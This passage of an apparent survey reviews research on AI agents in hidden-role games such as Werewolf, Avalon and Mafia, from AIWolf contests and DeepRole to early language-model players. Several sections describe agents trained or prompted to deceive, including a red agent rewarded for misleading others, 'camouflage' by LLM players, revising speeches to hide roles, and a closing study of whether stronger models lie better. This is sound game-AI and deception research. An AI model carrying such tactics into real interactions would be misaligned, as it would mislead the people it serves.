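The Possessed has a harder decision because it does not know who the wolf is. A false Seer claim can discredit the real Seer, but a random accusation would hit the wolf one time in four. It is safer to wait until another player claims to be the Seer and then accuse that player, who is probably telling the truth.

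### What the first contest showed

The first contest took place in August 2015 at a Japanese conference for game developers. Thirty-eight programs played in the preliminary round, and the best 15 went on to a final of 1,124,890 games.

In the preliminary round, the best program won 49% of its games and the worst 36%. Low win rates are expected because most seats belong to the village, which usually loses. The recursion used earlier for eight players gives a baseline, assuming that the line-up was the fifteen-player one in the table, that everyone votes at random and that the Bodyguard never saves anyone. The wolves' side then wins 75% of games, and a program that gets its role at random wins 38%. The worst entry was therefore close to the random-voting baseline, and the best was about 11 percentage points above it. A program that controls one seat in fifteen has limited influence on the result.

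Toriumi and colleagues found that the top five finalists were significantly stronger than the other ten. In every role, programs that reached the final outperformed those that did not, most clearly as Seer and Werewolf, where the gap was four to five percentage points. Skill as the Medium hardly mattered. Some high-ranking programs did worse as the Possessed than lower-ranking ones, which suggests that this role needs a different skill from the others.

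Few of these programs played with people. Deep Wolf played five-player games with four humans in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023). It won 56% of its games as a villager and 44% as the Possessed, about the same as the human averages of 55% and 45%. It won only 29% as the werewolf and 25% as the Seer, compared with 52% and 60% for the humans. Many of the individual players' scores are 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests only a handful of games per role, so the gaps are a rough guide at best.

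### From the protocol to ordinary language

AIWolf also has a natural-language division, AIWolfDial, in which programs talk in English or Japanese. *AIWolfDial 2024* (Kano, Sahashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight Japanese-language and five English-language teams entered that year's contest. By then entrants were building on language models and putting much of their effort into controlling what the models said. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* describes one team's system, which gave its model summaries of the conversation and a fixed character to keep it consistent.

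Another team, sUper_IL, gave its werewolf a set of persuasion strategies. *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies* (2024) reports that the team's system had the highest win rate overall, and the highest as werewolf in both languages. The team credited the persuasion strategies, which is plausible, but the system also analysed the game situation before speaking, and the contest results cannot show how much each contributed.

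Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) report in *AIWolfDial 2025* that seven of the eight entries in the 2025 contest used language models. CanisLupus, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote a private memo of its suspicions and plans every turn. Character-Lab, built on GPT-5 mini, kept probabilities for each player's role and a record of who trusted whom. GPTaku followed hand-written rules based on expert play and used ChatGPT only to put its moves into words. Under one rule, a plain villager falsely claims to be the Seer. The rules were too rigid for unexpected situations.

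Judging had to change too. The protocol division ranks programs by win rate alone, whereas AIWolfDial also asks people to rank them on whether they:

- speak naturally;
- respond to the context;
- avoid contradicting themselves;
- act in line with what they say;
- stay in character.

In 2025, four people judged ten games in each track, and for the first time the organisers also had language models (GPT-4o and GPT-5) rank the players. The models' rankings mostly agreed with the human ones. One exception was how well Character-Lab responded to context in the five-player games. People placed it second from last, with an average rank of 3.62 out of 5, while the two models gave it 2.50 and 2.66 on the same games, which put it in the upper half.

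The entries that talked best did not always win the most games. In the five-player games, people ranked sunamelli first on three of the five criteria and second on the other two, and it won 60% of its games. CanisLupus ranked near the middle for naturalness but won 67%. People scored yharada highest for naturalness, but it won only 46%.

The eighth entry, mille, used no language model. Its author adapted a program from the 2017 protocol contest, translating its messages into English and matching the other players' sentences to the nearest protocol message. The matching worked badly because it classified too many sentences as role claims or Seer results. People ranked mille last on every criterion, but it won 44% of its games, while Character-Lab won 35%. Each played fewer than 80 games, with different teammates and opponents, so the results don't show that mille was the better player. They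 also don't show that fluent speech gave Character-Lab much of an advantage.

In the entries' combined results, the village won 71 of 120 five-player games, or 59%. It would have won 47% if everyone had voted at random. The village therefore gained something from discussion, though perhaps only what the Seer told it.

*A Comparative Analysis of Protocol and Natural Language in Conveying Tactics* (Mikami and Yamato, 2026), published in Japanese, looked more closely at how talk affects votes by extracting role guesses and attempts to steer votes from game logs. Some agents guessed roles accurately but could not change anyone's vote, while others led the village despite guessing wrongly. Every message in the protocol has one clear meaning, but in ordinary language an agent can also gain influence through phrasing.

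The 2025 contest added a thirteen-player track, in which agents showed weaknesses that had mostly gone unseen in the smaller game. They left direct questions unanswered, overlooked role claims and repeated themselves. One complained that it was quiet before anyone had had a chance to speak. Several agreed, one after another, with whatever had just been said, and the wolves made little use of their private channel. Kano and colleagues thought the entrants might have had too little practice with the new format.

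The most recent contest took place in July and August 2026, in English only. AIWolfDial's call for entries listed five- and nine-player games with fixed turns, and a five-player "anytime" track in which agents choose when to speak, up to four times a day. Judges again used win rates, human rankings and a language model's rankings.

*Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for the anytime track. Whenever somebody speaks, or after ten seconds of silence, the agent drafts several thoughts and a language model scores each from 1 to 5 on whether it is worth saying now. In an open discussion, the agent speaks if the best thought scores at least 4.0. If someone else is expected to reply, the agent interrupts only if that thought scores at least 4.3.

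Claiming to be the Seer, the decision that mattered most in the older programs, is still largely scripted. When the agent plays the Seer, it reports its results at the start of each day without going through the scoring. When it plays the Possessed, it has an instruction to falsely claim to be the Seer on the first day. That instruction has a weight of one million, so the agent almost always retrieves it.

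Tanaka and colleagues showed replays to ten people to compare their agent with a simpler one that decided when to speak based on whose turn it seemed to be. Their agent had higher average ratings on all six measures, but no difference was statistically significant. Four people preferred the simpler agent, three preferred the researchers' agent and three saw no difference. Viewers complained that players ignored direct questions, probably because the researchers' agent needs five calls to a language model before it can answer.

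### Finding liars in human games

The AIWolf programs judged other programs. Researchers studying human games examine whether people's speech reveals their role, even when they are trying to hide it.

*Are you a Werewolf?* (Chittaranjan and Hung, 2010) used three hours of audio-visual recordings to study cues such as how long players spoke and how often they interrupted, ignoring the words themselves. Its best classifier improved on the baseline by 87% at detecting deceptive roles. This is a relative improvement, such as a rise from 30% to 56%, and not an accuracy. With so little data, the classifier may also have learned the habits of particular players.

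de Ruiter and Kachergis (2018), in *The Mafiascum Dataset*, had far more text. Mafiascum is an internet forum where a single game day usually lasts two weeks. They collected 685 games and put everything one player wrote in one game into a document, which gave 9,676 documents averaging 3,940 words. They described each document by 20 hand-picked features, such as sentence length and the share of pronouns, together with the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words' meanings. A logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of these features turned into a probability, then estimated whether the writer was mafia.

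Given a random mafioso and a random townsperson, the classifier rated the mafioso as more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its average precision, which measures how many of the players it ranks as most suspicious really are mafia, was 0.29, versus 0.23 for guessing.

Longer documents improved the classifier's accuracy up to a point. It picked the mafioso from a pair 68% of the time when documents had 5,000 to 7,000 words, and 65% of the time across all documents over 5,000 words. The paper's abstract, however, gives the 68% figure for all documents over 5,000 words.

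Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, ran their own games to get simpler rules and cleaner data. They recruited 460 people online, who played by text chat under false names, and analysed 44 games with 421 players and 2,162 messages. They compared three classifiers based on BERT and GPT-2, two early language models:

- The first reads only the suspect's own messages.
- The second reads the conversation up to each of the suspect's messages, estimates whether a mafioso wrote that message, and averages the results.
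- The third learns to predict what a mafioso or a bystander would say next. It then asks which role makes the suspect's actual words more likely, and applies Bayes' rule.

The second and third did better than the first, so it helps to know what a player was replying to. Of the 349 players who wrote anything, 84 (24%) were mafia. Someone who labelled players at random in that proportion would be right about 63% of them but catch only 24% of the mafia. The classifiers ranked mafia players as more suspicious than bystanders, but Ibraheem and colleagues judged them "not accurate enough to reliably identify deceptive players in a game".

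Ibraheem and colleagues and de Ruiter and Kachergis compared their classifiers with chance and with other classifiers, but not with human judges reading the same messages, so none of this shows that a classifier can beat people. Earlier research cited by Ibraheem and colleagues found that people struggle to tell lies from truth, though there is some evidence that they beat chance at Mafia. A Mafiascum member found that in most situations in beginners' games, players eliminated mafiosi more often than a random vote would. De Ruiter and Kachergis caution that special roles such as the Seer may explain this.

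### How human liars talk

The mafia in Ibraheem and colleagues' games often told no lie that other players could check. Some said it was too early to decide, although they knew everybody's role. Others cast suspicion on bystanders for sounding too casual about a death, or invented motives for them. An honest but mistaken bystander could have said any of these things.

Silence was more revealing, since 69 of the 72 players who never wrote a message were bystanders. About 21% of bystanders stayed silent, compared with 3% of the mafia. The mafia could also chat privately at night, which may explain part of the gap. A player who learned of this pattern could easily break it by sending a greeting.

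On Mafiascum, liars posted less often than honest players but wrote longer messages, so their total output was about the same. De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest that honest players post ideas as they occur to them, while the mafia may hold back in some situations and add more detail when they do post. Liars also wrote shorter sentences, used "but" more often, and used more third-person and fewer second-person pronouns, which might mean they were trying to persuade the group more than converse with individual players.

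These differences are tiny. Message length was among the strongest cues, but a random mafioso would have longer messages than a random townsperson only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In *Werewolf Among Us*, Lai and colleagues (2022) studied persuasion rather than lying. Using video and transcripts of games with four to six people, they tested how well programs could identify a speaker's persuasion strategy and predict the outcome of the players' deductions. The accuracy expected from guessing a strategy depends on how common each strategy is, not on the number of werewolves. Neither task measures whether a program is better than the players at finding the werewolf, but the dataset lets researchers study how an accusation wins support, which a list of suspicious words cannot explain.

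The cues also change between settings. De Ruiter and Kachergis tested 18 features that a review of 44 earlier studies had linked to lying. Only six were significantly linked to lying on Mafiascum, four of them in the opposite direction from the earlier studies. Liars wrote less than honest players on a Chinese Mafia site, where players had three minutes to choose whom to eliminate, but liars in an email experiment wrote more. Results differed even within Mafiascum. One member had found that newcomers who greeted everyone at the start were more likely to be mafia, but De Ruiter and Kachergis did not find this pattern among mostly experienced players.

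## Agents that play without speaking, 2015 to 2022

Cues in players' speech are weak and change from one group to the next. Some researchers removed conversation to see how well a program could play by watching only what players do. They began with The Resistance, the game Avalon is based on, which has no Merlin or Assassin but leaves the same public record.

### Teaching a search program to bluff

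Monte Carlo tree search picks a move by simulating thousands of games from the current position, trying the moves that have done well so far more often. It brought large advances in computer Go, but in a game with hidden roles, part of the position is hidden from the program. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) handles this by making a new guess at the hidden facts for each simulation. It groups the results by information set, the set of positions a player cannot tell apart, so that the program cannot plan as if its guesses were known to be true.

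A spy that searches in this way cannot bluff. It knows its own card, so it is a spy in every simulation, its simulated opponents learn to treat it as one, and the search finds no benefit in hiding its role. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty* (Whitehouse, 2014) describes a remedy, developed with Powley and Cowling, in which the spy also simulates games where it holds a different card. The three published on the subject in 2015. The good players infer roles from their own searches. If a move occurs mainly in simulations where two particular players are the spies, they suspect that pair when they see the move.

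Whitehouse ran 1,000 five-player games for each match-up. Ordinary spies won 71.7% of games against opponents who drew no inferences and 5.3% against opponents who did. Against the opponents who drew inferences, spies that simulated holding other cards still won only between 9% and 12%. They won 37.0% when they also bluffed by choosing, from the moves nearly as good as the best one, the move that the search had favoured most across all the cards they might have held. These bluffing spies had twice as many simulations per decision as their opponents. They were still far from optimal, since Carminati and colleagues' exact solution implies that some spy strategy would have won at least 70% of games against the same opponents.

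### Counterfactual regret minimization

Serrino and colleagues built DeepRole, an agent that plays five-player Avalon with the Merlin and Assassin roles. It adapts counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the method behind the programs that first beat leading human players at two-player poker.

CFR begins with an arbitrary strategy for every player and improves it over many rounds of self-play. At each information set, it works out how much better the player would have done by always taking a particular action there. It adds this difference, the regret, to a running total:

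R_new(I, a) = max(R_old(I, a) + v(I, a) − v(I), 0)

Here v(I) is the value of the current strategy at information set I, and v(I, a) is the value if the player always takes action a at I but keeps the rest of the strategy the same. The values are "counterfactual" because they are calculated as if the player had been trying to reach I. Each hidden state counts in proportion to the chance that the deal and the other players' choices lead to it. In the next round, the player takes each action with a probability proportional to its total regret.

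Suppose a player approves or rejects a team with equal probability, and that approving is worth 0.2 and rejecting −0.2. The mixture is worth 0, so approving gets a regret of 0.2 and rejecting gets 0. In the next round the player always approves. The others adapt, and now approving is worth −0.3 and rejecting 0.1. The regret for approving stays at 0.2, while the regret for rejecting rises to 0.4, so the player then approves with probability 1/3. The final strategy is an average over the rounds.

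### Why the guarantee from poker does not carry over

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) gives the underlying theorem, which states that if neither player's average regret exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average strategy. A player who follows such a strategy is nearly safe against any opponent.

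The theorem requires exactly two players with opposed interests. Avalon has two opposed teams, but their members hold different information and cannot act as one player. According to *Easy as ABCs* (2024), CFR in general guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play that no player could improve on by committing to another strategy in advance. The pattern may depend on timing, such as one player approving only in rounds when another rejects. Averaging each player's strategy separately loses that coordination, so the averages may not form an equilibrium.

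Even an exact equilibrium would guarantee less in these games than in two-player poker. Ganzfried (2020), in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, points out that games with more than two players can have several equilibria with different values, and that following one of them guarantees nothing. Teammates who follow different equilibria may work against each other. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports that in three-player poker, CFR came close to equilibrium in the tiny game of Kuhn poker but not in Leduc hold 'em.

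In Avalon, CFR does not guarantee a strategy that "at worst, ties against any opponent", which is how MIT News' *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games* describes what it produces. That description may be true of two-player poker, but Serrino and colleagues had to run experiments to find out how well DeepRole played Avalon.

### Sixty deals and one deduction

DeepRole keeps a belief over all 60 ways of dealing the roles, from the viewpoint of an outsider who has seen every public event but no cards. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule, with a separate factor for each player's actions:

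b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × c(ρ, h) × π₁ × π₂ × π₃ × π₄ × π₅

The starting probability b(ρ) is 1/60 for every deal. Each π is the chance that one player, holding the card that ρ gives them, would have acted as they did. The term c is 1 if the deal fits the public record h and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, where Jon and Kai fail a two-player mission, an outsider begins with ten possible evil pairs. Each pair covers six deals, because there are three possible Merlins and two possible Assassins. The failure rules out the three pairs that include neither Jon nor Kai, which leaves 42 deals. Ines also knows that she is good, so she is left with five pairs. If she weights them equally, the probability she assigns to Jon being evil rises from 1/2 to 3/5, and so does the probability for Kai.

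The term c is necessary because this version of CFR calculates each player's likelihood separately. If Lena and Milo were the evil pair, Jon and Kai would both be good and would both have played success. Each player's behaviour is possible when considered alone, so the product of the five π terms stays above zero. But two successes cannot produce a failed mission, so c rules out this deal.

Votes then shift the weights among the deals that remain. Suppose Kai rejects the next team, and that an evil player in his position would do so 80% of the time and a good one 40%. The three pairs that include Kai now weigh twice as much as the two that don't:

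| Possible evil pair | Weight before Kai's vote | Weight after it |
|---|---|---|
| Jon and Kai | 1/5 | 2/8 |
| Kai and Lena | 1/5 | 2/8 |
| Kai and Milo | 1/5 | 2/8 |
| Jon and Lena | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| Jon and Milo | 1/5 | 1/8 |

Ines's suspicion of Kai rises from 60% to 75%. Her suspicion of Jon falls to 50%, although he has done nothing new, and her suspicion of Lena and Milo falls from 40% to 37.5%.

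DeepRole takes the percentages for each vote from the strategies that CFR has computed. The agent therefore expects other players to behave as it would in their seats, and someone who votes for an unrelated reason can mislead it. The same calculation lets it estimate how its own moves look to others. Serrino told MIT News that after going on a failed two-player mission, the agent would probably not propose that pair again, because the other players would suspect it.

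### Forty-five networks, trained from the end

Avalon is far too large for CFR to work through in full. The longest possible game has 25 proposals. Each proposal names one of ten teams, and the five votes can produce a given result in 16 ways, so there are 160^25 public histories, or about 1.3 × 10^55. Serrino and colleagues based their lower bound of 10^56 information sets on this count. The count is smaller than their bound, but the bound still holds because each history corresponds to many information sets once private knowledge is included. Two-player limit poker has about 10^14 information sets.

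DeepRole therefore looks ahead only to the next proposal and uses a neural network to estimate how the game will go from there. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of missions won (none, one or two), missions lost (none, one or two) and proposal number within the round (one to five). Each network takes as input the proposer's identity and the 60 probabilities that make up the belief.

Each network estimates the good side's chance of winning under each of the 60 deals. Simple arithmetic then converts these probabilities into the values CFR needs. If good wins 70% of the time under some deal, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that deal is worth 0.4 to every good player and −0.4 to every evil one. This win-probability layer prevents the network from giving teammates contradictory values. A network with the kind of output layer used in poker needed more training data and made larger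 errors on new positions.

Serrino and colleagues trained the networks in reverse order, starting from the end of the game. On the fifth proposal, with two missions won and two lost, the game is about to end, so CFR can calculate with actual wins and losses. They generated 120,000 such situations at random, solved each with 1,500 rounds of CFR, and trained a network to reproduce the answers. They then used that network to solve the fourth proposal, and worked back in this way to the start of the game. The process took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and one graphics chip, and used no human games.

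When versions of DeepRole played each other, the full agent was the strongest. A version without the win-probability layer was weaker, and one that also lacked the deduction step was the weakest.

### DeepRole against people

Serrino and colleagues then put DeepRole on ProAvalon.com, where people play Avalon with a public text chat, and collected 2,189 games that mixed people and agents. The people knew which players were agents and could chat freely. DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages.

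The table shows how often the fifth player won, with standard errors. The last column comes from games between five people and counts every seat.

| Fifth player's side | DeepRole joins four DeepRoles | Human joins four DeepRoles | DeepRole joins four humans | Human joins four humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 46.9 ± 0.6% | 38.8 ± 1.3% | 60.0 ± 5.5% | 48.1 ± 1.2% |
| Good | 34.4 ± 0.7% | 25.6 ± 1.5% | 51.4 ± 8.2% | 40.3 ± 1.5% |
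| Evil | 65.6 ± 0.9% | 57.8 ± 2.0% | 67.4 ± 7.1% | 59.7 ± 1.9% |

DeepRole won 60.0% of its games with four humans, while a human playing with four other humans won 48.1%. DeepRole played only 80 such games, so the gap is about two standard errors overall and only about one for the good and evil sides separately. By chance, DeepRole was evil in 43 of the 80 games (54%) rather than the expected 40%, which helped it because the evil side wins more often. With the expected mix of roles, it would have won about 57.8%, and its lead would be less than two standard errors.

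The evidence is much firmer for games in which one person joined four DeepRoles, because people played 1,451 of them. People won eight percentage points less often than a fifth DeepRole did in their place, a difference of more than five standard errors. But the DeepRoles didn't answer people's messages, and DeepRole had trained only with copies of itself, so part of its advantage may be familiarity with its partners.

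DeepRole probably played at least as well as the average ProAvalon regular, without the conversation that people consider central to the game. Serrino and colleagues could not measure how skilled those regulars were. The probability the agent assigned to the true evil pair rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded, but in games where three missions failed, it had often not identified the evil players.

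The results also suggest that playing without speech hurts the good side's chances. When DeepRole played all five seats, good won 34.4% of games, about half the two-thirds win rate possible with private channels. But nobody has shown that DeepRole plays the silent game optimally, so weak play may explain part of the difference.

Players' recordings of two games show how DeepRole handled Merlin's dilemma. In one, DeepRole played Merlin and concealed Merlin's knowledge by repeatedly rejecting all-good teams, which exasperated a good teammate. In the other, a human Merlin repeatedly proposed all-good teams, and DeepRole, playing the Assassin, identified that player as Merlin and won.

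### An agent for the Assassin's guess

The Assassin's guess is simple enough to study separately. *Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance* (Chuchro, 2022) used ProAvalon's public archive, which has nearly 6,000 five-player games with Percival and Morgana but contains no chat.

Chuchro described each good player by four facts: how many of their votes were correct, how many of their proposals were correct, whether their first proposal was correct, and whether they were the first to propose the all-good team. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of these facts, then picked the player most likely to be Merlin. It was right 45.9% of the time, compared with 44.8% for human Assassins and 33.3% for random guessing. More complex neural networks did worse because they memorised the training games.

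The classifier's lead over people is too small to mean much, especially as Chuchro tried every combination of nine candidate facts and kept the best. In one test set of 455 games, the classifier and the human were both right in 96, only the classifier was right in 112, and only the human was right in 109. If their successes were unrelated, both would have been right in about 94, so people and the classifier seem to identify different Merlins, perhaps because people could also use the chat.

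### Villagers who invent a signal

Without speech, Werewolf players have little information except each other's votes. *RLupus* (Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi, 2021) let villagers send each other short signals that had no meaning at first. The wolves followed fixed rules, while the villagers learned both their signals and their votes by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward.

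With six villagers, three wolves and no special roles, the villagers won 4.4% of games without a signal, 19% with one yes-or-no bit and 45% with nine bits. If everyone votes at random, the villagers win 3.1% of games, because they must eliminate a wolf in all three votes (3/8 × 1/3 × 1/4).

A richer signal did not always help the villagers. When each of the nine symbols could take nine values instead of two, they won only 19% of games. With 21 players, they won 42% of games without a signal, 25% with one bit and 98% with nine bits. Brandizzi and colleagues suspect that the villagers with one bit had explored too few strategies during training.

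These gains depended on weak wolves. Braverman and colleagues proved that if the wolves imitate villagers perfectly, no signal can raise the win rate of a village without a Seer above the 3.1% it would get by voting at random. The standard wolves in *RLupus* voted at random among the villagers and so never voted for each other, which could give them away. When they all voted for the same villager instead, a one-bit signal raised the villagers' win rate only from 3% to 8%. Brandizzi and colleagues kept the wolves' behaviour fixed because opponents who were also learning would have complicated their study of how communication emerges.

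### Rewarding deception directly

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser trained agents for every side of their game, Rescue the General, in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022). In the main version, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of a map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and a neutral green player cuts down trees. The players can only move and shoot. Only the red player can see the roles of nearby players.

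In half of the training runs, the red player received a bonus for misleading the others. The bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = (chance that a player with the true role takes this action) / (chance that a player of unknown role takes it)

By Bayes' rule, ρ is the factor by which an observer's belief in the true role changes. If red players take an action 60% of the time and an observer expects it from an unknown player 20% of the time, the action triples the observer's suspicion and reduces the agent's reward by log 3. An action that halves suspicion increases the reward by log 2. To calculate this, each agent learned to predict what the others believed about it.

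The blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.707 against red players without the bonus and 0.617 against red players with it. A blue player who used only the number of players in each role would average 0.659. Watching the game may therefore have made the blue players' estimates worse when the red players were deceptive, but the margin of error (±0.08) is too wide to be sure.

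Deception raised red's average score only from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where −10 means that blue rescued the general and 10 means that red killed him. Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus. The green player learned to deceive on its own. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pose as green, which made blue hostile to green players and gave green a reason to hide. They also built a voting system for removing players but excluded it from the experiments because the agents never learned to use it well.

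### Hidden Agenda

Voting did work in *Hidden Agenda* (2022), a game that Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, modelled partly on Among Us. Four crewmates carry fuel cells to the centre of a two-dimensional map while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. A vote begins when a crewmate witnesses a freezing attempt, or after 200 time steps without a vote. For 25 steps, players can see one another's votes and change their own. They have no other way to communicate.

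The researchers first trained a standard reinforcement learning agent ten times, and each time the impostor ended up winning most games by freezing the crew. They then gave the agents extra help during training. The part of the network that estimates how well a game is going was given everyone's role, and each agent was also trained to predict the roles from what it had observed. The agents did not have access to the hidden roles during play.

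Of ten runs with the improved agents, five ended with the impostor winning mainly by freezing crewmates, three with the crew winning mainly by voting, and two with the crew winning mainly by delivering fuel. Kopparapu and colleagues call these outcomes equilibria but point out that they are not Nash equilibria. Once one team started winning quickly, the other had too few successes to learn from and never learned to counter it. In the runs that the crew came to dominate, the crewmates had learned early in training to identify the impostor.

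The crewmates in the fuel-delivering runs tended to work in pairs, and partners usually voted alike. Human players of Among Us use the same buddy system, since a surviving partner can name the killer. In one game from the study, the impostor tried and failed to freeze a crewmate. The others, apparently unsure which of the two had attacked, voted out the innocent one. After a second failed attempt, the intended victim voted for the impostor almost continuously until another crewmate switched its vote, and the crew won.

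It is hard to tell how much of this is general skill at finding impostors. The same five networks trained together throughout a run, with the same one always playing the impostor. The crewmates may have learned to recognise that opponent's behaviour, and Kopparapu and colleagues did not test them against an impostor from another run.

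## The first language model players, 2023 and 2024

DeepRole and the *Hidden Agenda* agents needed long training and never spoke. In 2023, researchers found a quicker way to build a player that talks. They sent a language model such as ChatGPT a prompt, a text that described the game and asked what to say and do, without changing the model itself. Most of these experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models are far stronger, so the scores below reflect only the models of that period.

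### Fitting a game into a prompt

In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023), Xu, Wang and colleagues had seven copies of GPT-3.5 play Werewolf. The game had two werewolves, two villagers, a Seer, a guard (another name for the Doctor) and a witch, who can save one victim and poison one player per game.

The standard version of GPT-3.5 could read only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, too few for a whole game's discussion. Xu and colleagues therefore put three things into each prompt:

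- **Recent messages.** The agent saw the latest 15.
- **Important messages.** A simple rule gave 5 points to the message that told the agent its role, 4 to an elimination, 3 to a revealed or suspected role, 2 to the use of a potion and 1 to anything else. The highest scorers went into the prompt.
- **A reflection.** The model picked five questions from a list for its role, such as whether the Seer should reveal a result, and added two of its own. A search program found earlier messages that bore on each question. The model answered the questions, then condensed everything into a short summary of the situation.

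The agents could also draw on earlier games. After each game, the researchers stored every reflection with the reply that followed it and a score. A winner's replies scored 1,000 minus the number of days the game had lasted, and a loser's scored the number of days, so quick wins ranked highest and quick defeats lowest. In a new game, the program looked up replies from similar situations. The model compared the lowest-scoring one with several from the middle of the range, then wrote a sentence of advice for its own use.

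The advice could be very vague. One example recommended voting to kill someone "based on your observation and analysis". Each version of the experiment ran for 50 games, and only the village received advice. The village won more often with advice in most versions, but a larger store of games did not reliably help. The wolves also behaved differently, though they received no advice, so they were not the constant baseline Xu and colleagues intended.

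One complete turn printed in the paper shows that these steps could contradict one another. The moderator asks the agent, playing the witch, whom to protect. While answering its preparatory questions, the agent twice decides to save its poison until it knows more, and it repeats this in its reflection. It then announces that it votes to kill Player 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues cite a nearly identical reply as an example of hallucination, meaning output that contradicts the facts or itself.

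### Trust, confrontation, camouflage and leadership

Xu and colleagues reported four kinds of behaviour that they had not programmed:

- **Trust** means treating another player as a teammate, for example by believing their accusation and voting with them. Saying "I agree" was not enough to count.
- **Confrontation** covers accusations, attacks and attempts to protect the other side's targets.
- **Camouflage** means hiding a role or misleading others. One Seer had checked Player 1 and found a wolf. To keep its role secret, it told the village that Player 1 might be a wolf because Player 1 had been talking a lot.
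- **Leadership** means trying to steer the group. One wolf, posing as a villager, asked the Seer to say who the wolves were.

It is less clear whether the models had worked out these strategies themselves. Confrontation includes the wolves' kills at night, which are part of the rules. Xu and colleagues saw similar behaviour after renaming the werewolves "pretty girls", but the model could still have recognised Werewolf from its rules. Most of the evidence is short extracts, which can show that a wolf claimed to be a villager but not whether the claim helped the wolves win.

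### Drafting a speech and revising it

An agent that reasons and speaks in one step may reveal information it should keep secret. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent playing Merlin that opposed a team by announcing that it was Merlin and that the team contained an evil player. The paper's remedy, Recursive Contemplation, has the agent consider what the other players might be thinking, write a private draft, consider how they would interpret it, and revise it before speaking.

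Here is an invented turn that follows the method. In a six-player game, Nora is Merlin and knows that Otto and Petra are evil. Otto proposes sending himself and Ravi on the first mission.

1. **Guess the other roles.** Nora marks Otto and Petra as certainly evil. She knows Ravi is good but marks his exact role as unknown.
2. **Think privately.** Otto could sabotage the mission, so Nora wants the others to reject the team.
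3. **Draft a speech.** She writes: "I am Merlin, and Otto is evil. Vote against this team."
4. **Ask how each role would take it.** The ordinary good players would probably reject the team. Percival would learn which of his two candidates is Merlin. The Assassin would learn it too, and could win by naming Nora even after three successful missions.
5. **Revise the thoughts and the speech.** Nora decides to give a reason that any good player might have. Her new speech is: "Otto chose himself before we know anything about anyone. I'd like to see a different pair go first."

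The other players hear only the last version.

With this method, the good side won 83.3% of games against evil players who used ordinary step-by-step prompting, compared with 15.0% when both sides used ordinary prompting. Part of this gain came from a better model, because GPT-4 revised the drafts that GPT-3.5 wrote, while the players with ordinary prompting in those games used only GPT-3.5. Good players who used GPT-4 with ordinary prompting won 40.0%, so the method still looks valuable.

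The gain almost disappeared when the evil side also used the method. The good side then won 19.4% of games, compared with 15.0% when neither side used it. (Wang and colleagues report that the evil side won 70.6% of the games in which both sides used the method, which leaves a tenth of them unexplained.) The method therefore made a player stronger against simpler opponents but did little to change the balance between the sides.

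Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare individual replies. It preferred those written with the full method on all six measures, including logic and how well a player hid private information. But GPT-4 had revised those replies itself and may have favoured its own style.

The agents still missed deductions that experienced players find easy. When one of Percival's two candidates for Merlin proposed a team that included the other, the agent playing Percival drew no conclusion. The proposer was probably Morgana, because the real Merlin would be unlikely to pick an evil player.

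### ChatGPT against a simple program

*AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used a simple program as a baseline for five-player Avalon, since comparing prompts only with each other cannot show whether any of the players are good.

Their rule-based good player uses the same method as Ines's first calculation. It supports only the teams most likely to contain no evil player, and ignores speeches and past votes.

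Light and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) play one ordinary good player, while bots made the decisions for the other four players. They also asked ChatGPT which side each player was on.

| Player in the seat | Games won by the good side | Sides identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bot | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| ChatGPT, with discussion | 22.2% | 76.0% |
| ChatGPT, without discussion | 11.1% | 60.7% |

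With discussion, ChatGPT identified the sides slightly more accurately than the bot and still won less often. Light and colleagues concluded that it could deduce who was evil but could not turn that knowledge into good decisions. The bot's results come from 1,000 games and ChatGPT's from about 30, so the 16-point gap in wins is only about two standard errors. (Exactly 30 games could not produce a win rate of 22.2%.)

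ChatGPT seemed to do better as the Assassin, winning 66.7% of games with discussion, compared with 61.8% for the bot. But all of its wins came from correctly naming Merlin, which it did at twice the rate expected from guessing. It never won by making three missions fail. The bots could not talk, so a language model that knew their roles wrote their speeches. Light and colleagues suspected that these speeches gave Merlin away.

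When ChatGPT played all five seats in 60 games of Avalon, the good side won 16.7% of them, half its win rate when DeepRole played every seat without speaking. The good side completed three missions in about half of the games, but the Assassin then identified Merlin in about two thirds of those games.

### Whether stronger models lied better

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) tested lying more directly with a text game based on Mafia and Among Us. The players are locked in a house and search its rooms for a key, while one of them tries to kill the rest. Any other player in the room sees the murder. After each murder, the survivors each make one statement, then vote on whom to banish.

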